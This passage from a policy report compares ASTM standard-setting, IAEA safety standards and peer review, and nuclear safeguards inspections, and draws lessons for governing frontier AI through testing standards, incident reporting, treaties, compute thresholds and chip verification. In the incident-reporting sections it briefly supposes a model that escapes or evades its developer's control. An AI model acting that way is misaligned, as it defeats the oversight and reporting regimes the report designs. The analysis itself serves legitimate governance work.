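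ASTM also leads a centre for standards on emerging technologies, which has a $15 million grant from NIST, according to MyChesCo's *ASTM International to Lead New Standardization Center for Emerging Technologies*. In March 2026 the centre published a survey of AI standards that recommended a more agile approach to writing them, better training in risk evaluation, and benchmarks for factuality and trustworthiness (ASTM International, 2026). The survey is useful preparatory work and could lead ASTM towards standards for general-purpose models, but producing a test that a regulator could enforce would take much more work.

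### Applying the model to frontier AI

ASTM could contribute most to how AI models are tested. Its rules separate a test method, which produces a result, from a specification, which sets requirements that a product must meet. A test method must include a statement of precision and bias, which reports how much results vary when laboratories repeat the test and whether they are systematically too high or too low. Existing tests of frontier models would benefit greatly from such statements, because a legal limit on a model's score for biological-weapons assistance is of little use if two competent laboratories give the same model very different scores.

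ASTM can also move quickly once it has a draft. The two ballots can take as little as about two months in total, and a committee can run them at the same time for an urgent new standard. Resolving objections and designing a good experiment take additional time.

The balance rule would work less well. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a committee could easily find enough other members to outnumber them. Banks, software firms and hospitals that buy the models would count as users, but they mostly want models that are capable, cheap and reliable. A committee could therefore satisfy the rule without including anyone who knows about pathogens.

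This problem is less serious for the products ASTM usually covers. A badly built aeroplane endangers the pilot who bought it, and a toy with loose parts endangers the customer's child, so users and consumers have strong reasons to demand safety. But the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have used the model, and nobody on the committee would represent them by default, except perhaps a government agency or an academic in the general-interest group.

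The shortage of independent experts makes the problem worse. Many people who can test frontier models work for the developers or depend on them for contracts and access. ASTM partly addresses this by counting a consultant as a producer if all of its clients are producers. But an evaluator with nine developers and one government agency as clients may not be covered, although it has almost as much reason to keep the developers happy.

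ASTM would have more trouble than ISO handling confidential evidence. Its committees must admit visitors whenever they discuss the technical content of standards, even in executive meetings. Other members also receive an objector's written statement, so a biologist who thinks a test misses a dangerous technique would have to either describe the technique or make a vague objection that the committee could easily dismiss.

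ASTM allows a standard to have an "adjunct", such as a data set or software package that members approve but ASTM distributes separately. A confidential set of test questions could be an adjunct, but ASTM would have to change its rules so that only vetted members could inspect it. This would raise the same problem of trust as secret questions would at ISO.

A specification that limits dangerous capabilities could also conflict with ASTM's antitrust policy, which forbids committees from standardising a product in order to prevent the sale of versions that do not conform. The policy is sensible, because established companies could otherwise use a standard to shut out competitors. But a safety limit for frontier models is meant to stop the release of models that exceed it, so ASTM, like ISO, would do better to define the test and leave the limit to a government.

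Each government would also have to decide separately whether to use the test, since ASTM's members have no duty to adopt its standards.

### What would have to change

The easiest reform is to lower the cap on developers' share of votes. With ASTM's approval, a committee can classify its members under its own system. A frontier AI committee could limit developers to a third of official votes, count companies with large investments in a developer as part of the same voting interest, and reserve places for specialists in biology and security. Developers should still attend and explain how their models fail, because a committee without them could write a test that is easy to defeat.

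Developers could still block a draft with fewer votes. A third of 40 votes would give them 13, and they need only five. Lowering the approval threshold in the main committee would help, but it would also weaken the protection for other minorities. It would be better to have a regulator that can write its own rule when a committee fails to agree, as the CPSC did when ASTM's standard left out neck floats, because developers would then have less to gain from obstruction.

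Public-interest members need funding at ASTM for the same reasons as at ISO, and also because a member who fails to return three ballots in a row can lose the official vote. That rule is reasonable for companies with paid staff but harsh on volunteers. ASTM committees may raise money from their members for travel, but a biosecurity expert should not depend on a fund that developers pay into. Government grants would be better. NIST's $15 million for the ASTM-led centre shows that the US government is willing to pay for standards work, and a much smaller sum could support a dozen experts for several years.

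Legislators should also make outside checks compulsory, as Congress did for toys but the FAA did not for light aircraft. A developer could still sign a declaration, which makes a named person responsible, and agree to unrestricted access, as the FAA requires. But an accepted laboratory should repeat the important tests before release. The regulator should choose that laboratory, since the Gujarat experiment gives good reason not to let developers choose and pay their own. The regulator also needs a guaranteed budget, because audits done only when inspectors have time are a weak deterrent to a company in a hurry.

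Adoption outside the United States is the hardest change, because no ASTM rule can bring it about. Foreign regulators sometimes use ASTM standards directly. The European aviation regulator based its 2011 requirements for light-sport aeroplanes on an ASTM design standard, but it approved the designs itself, whereas the FAA relied on declarations. Other countries could likewise accept ASTM's test for an AI model and enforce it through their own systems.

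They could also agree to recognise one another's results. The FAA accepts foreign light-sport aircraft only from countries whose aviation agreements with the United States cover aeroplanes, because such an agreement shows that the FAA has examined the other country's regulatory system. Some aircraft makers sent their products through a third country for a signature. An AI agreement would need to identify the company that actually trained the model, or developers could do the same.

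China and the EU would probably accept an ISO standard more readily than one from an American association. ISO and ASTM already publish joint standards on additive manufacturing (3D printing) and could do the same for AI tests. ASTM's experts could develop a method and measure how well laboratories reproduce its results, and ISO's national bodies could then vote on the finished text. This would add several months, but governments that had voted for the test would find it harder to dismiss as American.

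## The IAEA's nuclear safety standards and peer review

The IAEA writes safety standards for reactors, medical radiation sources and radioactive waste. These are mostly non-binding, and the agency relies on national regulators to put them into practice and on foreign experts to review the regulators' work. It also has inspectors who check nuclear material under agreements that bind the states that sign them, and these inspectors are what people have in mind when they call for "an IAEA for AI". The safety standards and reviews are closer than the inspections to much of what the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models requested, including common standards, shared incident reports and trusted evaluation.

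### Who belongs and who decides

Only states can join the IAEA, and about 180 have. Under the IAEA's Statute, each member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year, approves the budget and admits new members. A company that runs a reactor has no vote, though its engineers may help draft standards.

The Board of Governors, which runs the agency between conferences, has 35 seats. The General Conference fills 22 of them for two-year terms, with seats reserved for each region. The outgoing Board fills the other 13 for one-year terms, choosing the ten agency members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the leading member of any region that the ten leave out. A leading nuclear power can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely, while most elected members must step down after one term. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions.

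This is a sensible compromise for a technology that a few countries dominate. An AI agency with the same rule would always seat the United States and China, but the other members could outvote them. The founders would need to agree on how to rank countries in AI, because an outgoing board has a stake in the ranking.

The Statute also forbids staff to take instructions from governments or to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. AI developers would surely demand at least these protections before letting an international official see an unreleased model.

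### Three tiers of standards

The IAEA published its first safety standard, on handling radioactive isotopes, in 1958. By March 2024 it had 134, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* by Delattre (2024), who headed the section that develops them. The standards form three tiers.

- The Safety Fundamentals are a single document with one objective, to protect people and the environment from radiation, and ten principles.
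- The Safety Requirements state what governments and operators must do to meet that objective. There are 14 of these documents, seven general and seven on particular kinds of facility or activity.
- The Safety Guides, well over a hundred of them, recommend ways to meet the requirements.

Emergency planning appears at all three levels of the IAEA's safety standards. One of the ten principles is to prepare for emergencies, a Requirements document lists the arrangements a country needs, and a guide gives criteria for deciding when to take protective action.

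A new standard starts with a short proposal, which specialist committees and the Commission on Safety Standards review. Agency staff then write a draft with experts from regulators and industry. Member states have 120 days to comment. The committees check how the drafters dealt with the comments, and the Commission endorses the final text. The Board of Governors must approve Fundamentals and Requirements, but the Director General can approve guides without the Board.

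Until the mid-1990s, different branches of the IAEA used different procedures, and some of the resulting publications were incompatible. The same could easily happen with AI if separate bodies wrote the standards for testing, security and incident reports.

The tiers would suit the biological-weapons test. Governments could approve the principle that nobody should release a model that meaningfully helps people make such weapons, and the requirement to test models for this. The agency's head could then approve a guide to the current test method and replace the guide when a better method appeared. But the IAEA says its process takes several years, and even a guide has to go through the committees and the 120-day comment period. An AI agency would need a much faster process for its guides.

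### Where the standards bind

Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the agency to set safety standards and apply them to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. A state that obtains reactor fuel through the IAEA must therefore follow the standards for that project. The agency applies its standards to other operations only where states ask it to.

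The IAEA has an internal regulator for its own laboratories. Outside experts reviewed this system in autumn 2024 and found it well established, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). However, the regulator is a member of the agency's staff, which limits its independence.

An AI agency could copy the IAEA's practice of tying assistance to safety by offering researchers computing power on condition that they follow its standards. This would reach universities and smaller countries, but the leading developers have their own computing power and could ignore the offer.

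For an ordinary reactor, the standards are legally binding only if a country makes them so. ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains that Britain's nuclear regulator used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its principles for judging whether a plant is safe. Other regulators write similar requirements into regulations or licence conditions. An operator that breaks a licence condition can lose the right to run its plant.

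Applying the IAEA's standards depends on a regulator with enough staff, money and legal power. The agency's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that, of the 112 states with published profiles of their radiation safety systems, 88 had regulatory systems that complied with the standards at a "satisfactory" level or better. The other 24 did not reach that level despite having access to the same documents, so making good standards available is not enough to ensure compliance.

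### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union publicly admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties at a special session of the IAEA's General Conference.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report an accident promptly if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country. It took effect only a month after it was adopted. A second treaty sets up a system for requesting and providing help after an accident. By the end of 2024, the notification treaty had 134 parties and the assistance treaty had 129, and 43 states had registered experts or equipment they could offer.

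Governments agreed impressively quickly to report nuclear accidents, but this duty requires almost nothing of them until an accident happens. Neighbouring countries can also measure radiation, so a state that doesn't report an accident will probably be found out. By contrast, if thieves copied a frontier model's weights, or a model escaped its developer's control for a few hours, the incident might go unnoticed outside the company.

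### A convention without penalties

Neither of these treaties requires a country to run its reactors safely. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which took effect in 1996, addresses safety at civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have national safety requirements, a licensing system, inspections, and powers to suspend or revoke a licence. It must also give its regulator adequate money and staff, and keep the regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder keeps the main responsibility for safety and must report significant incidents to the regulator.

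The convention is less strict about old reactors. A country that cannot upgrade an unsafe plant should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account.

In the preamble, the parties call the treaty an "incentive Convention" and say that it commits them to principles rather than detailed standards. Each party writes a national report on how it has carried out its duties, and the others read it and send written questions. The parties then meet at least once every three years to discuss the reports in confidence. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they must consult each other at a meeting of the parties, but the treaty doesn't provide for a court, fines or suspension.

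The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety most recently met in Vienna in April 2026. Their *Summary Report* (2026) records both serious work and obvious neglect.

| Part of the review | What the 98 parties did |
|---|---|
| National reports | 13 sent none and 11 sent theirs late |
| Written questions | 65 parties asked 5,481, and 33 asked none |
| Answers | 5,246 on time, 156 late, 79 questions unanswered |
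| Meeting | 87 attended, of whom eight gave no presentation |

None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so these figures look worse than they are. But China, which has one of the largest nuclear programmes, reported late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plants, was one of three countries that did not answer the written questions they received. Iran has a nuclear power plant at Bushehr and has never joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

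The parties split into seven groups for the discussions, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. The groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions for particular countries. Each group adopts its conclusions by consensus, and the country under review is a member, so it must agree to any blunt criticism they contain.

The meeting also dealt with Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia has occupied since 2022. One party reported that it could fulfil its duties only in part because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government said Russia's presence at the plant was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating it. Other parties disputed the reporting, and the convention offered the parties no remedy except further discussion.

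### Reviewers who come by invitation

The IAEA also organises visits by foreign experts at the host country's request. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, launched in 2006, assesses a national regulator against the safety standards. The visiting team recommends improvements, the host draws up an action plan, and a follow-up team can return to check progress. Belgium, for example, hosted a mission in 2023 and a follow-up in March 2026.

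The service reached its 100th mission in 2018 (IAEA, 2018). In 2024 it carried out four full missions and three follow-ups, and states had requested more than 21 missions for 2025 and 2026. The IAEA recommends a mission every ten years. Its separate service for individual power plants, the Operational Safety Review Team, has carried out 227 missions and 167 follow-ups in just over 40 years. That is nearly three follow-ups for every four missions, which is a good rate for a voluntary system.

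A 2025 mission to China shows that countries will sometimes let experts from rival states review their nuclear regulators. The 24-member team included experts from the United States, Russia, Britain and France, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. They spent 12 days reviewing the regulator, and World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA* reported that their main concern was the regulator's need to keep pace with the industry's growth. In the nine years since the previous mission, in 2016, the number of working reactors in China had grown from 32 to 59.

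Reviews can also come too late to be most useful, because the host decides when to invite a team. Some countries planning their first reactor wait until the last of the IAEA's three phases for a new nuclear programme. The agency encourages them to ask earlier, when a weak regulator is easier to change, but it cannot require them to.

The European Union has removed much of this discretion through its nuclear safety directive, which requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years. NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* describes the IAEA's service as their "preferred choice". A law can thus make peer review compulsory while the reviewers remain advisers who cannot impose penalties.

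### What Fukushima changed

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires countries to separate nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Japan had accepted the convention long before the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and had hosted a regulatory review mission in 2007, but at the time of the accident its regulator was still part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan set up an independent regulator only in 2012.

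After the accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal, which could have been very expensive. The United States was among the opponents. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, the parties failed to agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

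The declaration contains much of what Switzerland wanted, but it is not legally binding. It calls for new plants to meet the design goal and for operators of older plants to make reasonably practicable improvements after regular safety assessments. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to its principles at their 2023 meeting. In 2026 they recorded that the national reports confirmed continued alignment with those principles, although each government writes its own report.

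The amendment rules would have made a binding change difficult even with more support. Without consensus, two-thirds of all parties must vote for an amendment and three-quarters must then ratify it. With today's membership, that is roughly 65 votes and 74 ratifications. Even then, the amendment would bind only the countries that had ratified it. Drafters of an AI treaty should not put technical limits in the main text if changing them would be this hard.

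### How well the model works

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed parties to the convention in 2010 for its report *Nuclear Safety*. Most that replied thought the convention useful, and they particularly valued the national reports and the duty to have a strong, independent regulator. The survey shows what governments think of their own arrangement, but not how many accidents the convention has prevented.

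There are good reasons to value IAEA peer review. Few countries have enough specialists to find every weakness in their own regulation, and visiting experts have often seen the same problem elsewhere. Governments also have less reason to hide a fault when admitting it brings advice rather than a fine. Membership is wide partly because there are no penalties, and the United States, Russia and China all take part in the same reviews.

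The parties have also shown that peer review can combine confidential discussions with public reports. After the 2017 meeting, all the national reports were public for the first time, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Reports from the 2026 meeting go online after 90 days unless the country concerned objects.

An obvious weakness of peer review is that governments can ignore good advice. Review missions keep finding regulators that need more independence, staff and expertise. The model also relies on nuclear operators' shared interest in preventing accidents, since a serious accident at any reactor can turn voters against all of them. AI developers share this interest less strongly and compete much more directly for the same customers.

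*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison note that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies play a large part in its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

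Private development of AI weakens the comparison with nuclear technology less for safety standards than for weapons, since companies also run many nuclear power plants. The speed of AI development is a much more serious problem for the comparison. A regulator that learns of a weakness in a reactor design may have decades to correct it while the reactor operates, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before the next review meeting.

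Candour may also be harder to achieve. Hatz discusses Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Explaining how a test draws out a model's hidden abilities could carry a similar risk.

### What AI would need

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what AI can learn from existing institutions, recommends building AI governance from industry standards, domestic regulation and international agreements. Nuclear safety works roughly this way, and the IAEA's experience suggests that domestic regulation should come first. An international standard for testing AI models for biological-weapons risks would achieve little in a country where no authority can demand the results or stop a model's release.

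The duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety are a good template for such an authority. A country that hosts a frontier developer would have to create a regulator with the power to license, inspect and suspend. A ministry that wants the country's AI companies to succeed should not also decide whether their models are safe. Japan's experience shows that governments can leave this kind of conflict of interest in place for years after promising to remove it.

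Incident reporting should start inside the company. Wallin and Reddie took the IAEA's emergency notification system as a template, but that system depends on a government knowing about the accident. AI developers would therefore need a legal duty to tell their national regulator about stolen weights, a model that evades its operators, or protections that fail dangerously. The regulator would then warn other governments if the danger could cross a border. The treaty should define these triggers precisely, because a company that has had an incident will prefer a narrow reading.

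AI near misses, meaning failures that harmed no one, should have their own reporting channel. The IAEA runs an international system through which countries share operating experience from nuclear plants, and AI regulators could run a similar one for these failures. Developers would report more freely if the shared version of each report left out their names.

AI safety reviews need to be compulsory, as reviews are under the EU's nuclear directive, and much more frequent than every ten years. Even the three-year cycle of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is too slow for frontier AI. Its parties also complain that the timetable is crowded, partly because so many countries without reactors take part. An AI treaty could instead require yearly reviews of the few countries that host frontier developers and let all other members read the reports and ask questions.

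The treaty would also need a faster way to call an emergency meeting. Under the nuclear convention, a country can request an extraordinary meeting, but a majority of the parties must support the request, and the meeting may then take up to six months to convene. The Call's signatories want governments to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but within six months, competitors' models might have crossed it too.

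Peer review for AI would need to cover companies as well as governments, because most of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. The IAEA offers useful precedents, since it sends operational review teams to individual plants and experts to assess reactor designs. In December 2024 its experts reviewed a small reactor design by the American company NuScale. A design review is fairly close to examining an AI model before release, except that the IAEA's reviewers come by invitation.

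Finding reviewers for AI would be harder than for nuclear power. A French reactor engineer can inspect a plant in Brazil without learning much that would help a competitor take its customers, but an engineer from one AI developer could learn a great deal in a week inside another that would help their own company compete. Review teams for AI would have to come mainly from governments, universities and independent evaluators, with the same duty of confidentiality as IAEA staff.

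The teams' findings must also lead to action. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes audits of models, information security and company governance, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. IAEA safety reviewers have no such power over reactors, and the governments that rejected a binding amendment after Fukushima would probably not give that power to an international body for AI. A more realistic rule would send the findings to the national regulator, which would have to respond publicly within a few weeks and explain any decision to allow the model's release.

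## The IAEA's safeguards inspections and proposals for an AI equivalent

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. The IAEA reviews a country's nuclear safety only if the country asks, but treaties require nearly every state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Inspectors check whether a state has diverted any of the uranium or plutonium it declared, or holds any it did not declare.

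### From the treaty to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament negotiations.

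Each state runs a national accounting system and declares its facilities and material. IAEA inspectors compare the declarations with operators' records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, widens this access. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, and inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but the NPT does not require one.

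Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, can veto them.

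Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even if it has not caught the state diverting any. This puts much of the burden of proof on the state, which matters for AI because a developer can also prevent a test by refusing access.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

Inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter, an amount the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Its glossary, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235.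 It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg in less enriched uranium.

The agency also aims to detect a loss of material within roughly the time a state would need to turn it into weapon components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency cautiously assumes the state has already built its secret facilities and tested everything else. The usual goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

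Suppose a factory makes plutonium fuel, and inspectors draw up a balance for the period since the last stocktaking.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured stock at the start | 400 |
| Received | +120 |
| Shipped out | −150 |
| Stock that should remain | 370 |
| Stock measured at the end | 364 |
| Unaccounted for | 6 |

The missing 6 kg may not have been stolen, because plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. If the balance's standard error is 2 kg, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 700 times, so inspectors would investigate even though it is less than a significant quantity. If the standard error is 6 kg, the same gap would be unremarkable. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg with a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors need a standard error of at most about 2.4 kg.

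This is hard to achieve at a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore calculate material balances more often and also rely on cameras and seals.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Accounting of this kind can be accurate and still miss a weapons programme. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors visited its declared nuclear fuel about twice a year and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting, in buildings their inspections did not cover.

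Iraq had also planned to misuse the material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to make a bomb from its highly enriched reactor fuel. It meant to extract the uranium between two inspections, but the Gulf War stopped the project. Inspectors visited every six months, which was too infrequent for material that the agency wanted to check about once a month.

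Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, including the material it hid, so the main gap was in how the agency carried out inspections. Inspectors went to declared sites and had few ways to learn about others. The Additional Protocol was the main response. The agency also began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment, and to use satellite images and intelligence from its members.

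An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's past mistake of relying on what states declared. It would need independent information, such as data on chip sales and electricity use, to find undeclared data centres.

### Iran after the finding of June 2025

In Iran, inspectors did find signs of undeclared activity. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to a later IAEA resolution (2026).

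On the day of the vote, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but a 12-day Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day and the inspection never took place. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

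The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. This contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA normally aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not verified the stock for 17 months.

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025). The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board demanded access again but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and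 access to nuclear*, 2026).

The referral came on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the original finding. The Board approved it by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the council unlikely for that reason. The council met on the subject in October, but Russia rejected the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality of* (2026), a report from Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV.

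An earlier referral, in 2006, had much greater effect. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. The agency's powers were broadly the same in both cases, but in 2006 the permanent members were willing to act together.

The sanctions rule in the 2015 nuclear deal did get round the veto. It brought the suspended sanctions back unless the council voted to keep them suspended, and they returned in 2025. But sanctions also need people to monitor them. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the UN's panel of experts, although 11 members supported it, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026).

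Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown of inspections. It told IAEA members in November that nobody could guarantee that the United States, a Board member, would not use information from inspections to plan more strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Western governments answer that inspectors are ready to return and face no technical obstacle. Iran is still legally required to allow inspections, but its argument shows why a state may fear even honest inspectors if they report to its enemies.

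States could have the same fear about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose that rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack critical AI infrastructure. If governments adopted that strategy, an agency's detailed records of where chips are and how they connect would also help them choose targets.

### Belfield's four institutions

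Belfield (2024) sets out the most detailed plan for AI equivalents of both the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions, which governments could build in stages.

1. National regulators would require developers to give notice of the largest training runs, assess their risks in advance and protect the models against theft. Auditors would check big data centres, and regulators could eventually refuse permission to release a model.
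2. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It could grow out of cooperation between AI safety institutes, start by checking whether companies keep their published promises, and inspect data centres much later.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would play the part of the NPT. Its members would not export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
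4. The United States and its allies would pool frontier training runs in a public-private project with strict security.

The plan relies on the chip agreement for enforcement. An AI company needs new generations of chips to remain competitive, so it could not rely on a stockpile if it broke the rules. Belfield also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item of sensitive nuclear equipment that exporting states control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could be enough to start a registry of chips.

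Future chips could help verify their own location. An inspector would send a coded signal and measure how long the chip takes to respond, since a chip that smugglers have moved farther away would take longer. Other features could limit how many chips a user can connect, or make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives an electronic permit.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and methods that need less computing. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Such an agency would be easier to found, but it could not reassure the US government about what happens in Chinese data centres because it could not enter them. China would also have little reason to trust an inspectorate attached to its rivals' joint AI project.

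### A treaty with a computing threshold

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* has a simpler structure. Developers would need rigorous oversight above a set computing threshold but could carry on as they do now below it. The AI safety institutes would do the inspecting, so governments would not need to found a large agency before starting work.

Institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because each may get deep access and the necessary security clearances only for models developed in its own country. The American institute would then test American models and share its findings with the others. This would require a lot of trust between rivals, and it differs from IAEA practice, in which the agency draws its own conclusions about each state.

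Proposals differ on what should happen when the evidence is unclear. Righetti would design tests strong enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that the model is safe. Their approach is closer to nuclear safeguards, where a failure to verify can itself justify a referral. It is the better rule for access and records, which a developer controls, but it is much harder to apply to capabilities because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe.

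Other researchers recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols. Such a treaty would be easier to sign, but governments could postpone the hard parts. Maas and Villalobos suggest listing the protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them.

### What inspectors would count

Most proposals rely on counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, and a large run needs buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* shows how little agreement there is on where to set the threshold.

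| Law or proposal | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Trager and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10<sup>26</sup> |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Belfield estimates that GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is above the lowest threshold, and that GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is still below the highest. The thresholds differ partly because some of the proposals would use their lower thresholds to restrict AI development severely, while the American order only required companies to report.

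The IAEA's method can be adapted to computing. Suppose an agency treats 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its significant quantity, and a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. The centre would reach the threshold in 29 days, so the agency would need to detect a secret run within about a month. In a year, the centre could perform about 1.26 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of that capacity to rule out a secret run of that size.

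Larger data centres would make this much harder. Belfield thinks a single run could use tens of millions of chips by 2030. With ten million, the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about seven hours, so inspectors could not rely on visits and would need continuous remote monitoring. One method Belfield discusses is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

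The threshold would also become outdated as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then two years from now a developer could do with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler propose a review every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computing used after the main training, or when the model answers questions.

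Counting chips avoids some of these problems, because a chip is a physical object with an owner and a location. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a chip registry shows only who could train a powerful model, not who has done so or what the model can do.

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed, evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

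Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model predicts three words in a row and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. The perplexity is the inverse of this mean, 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

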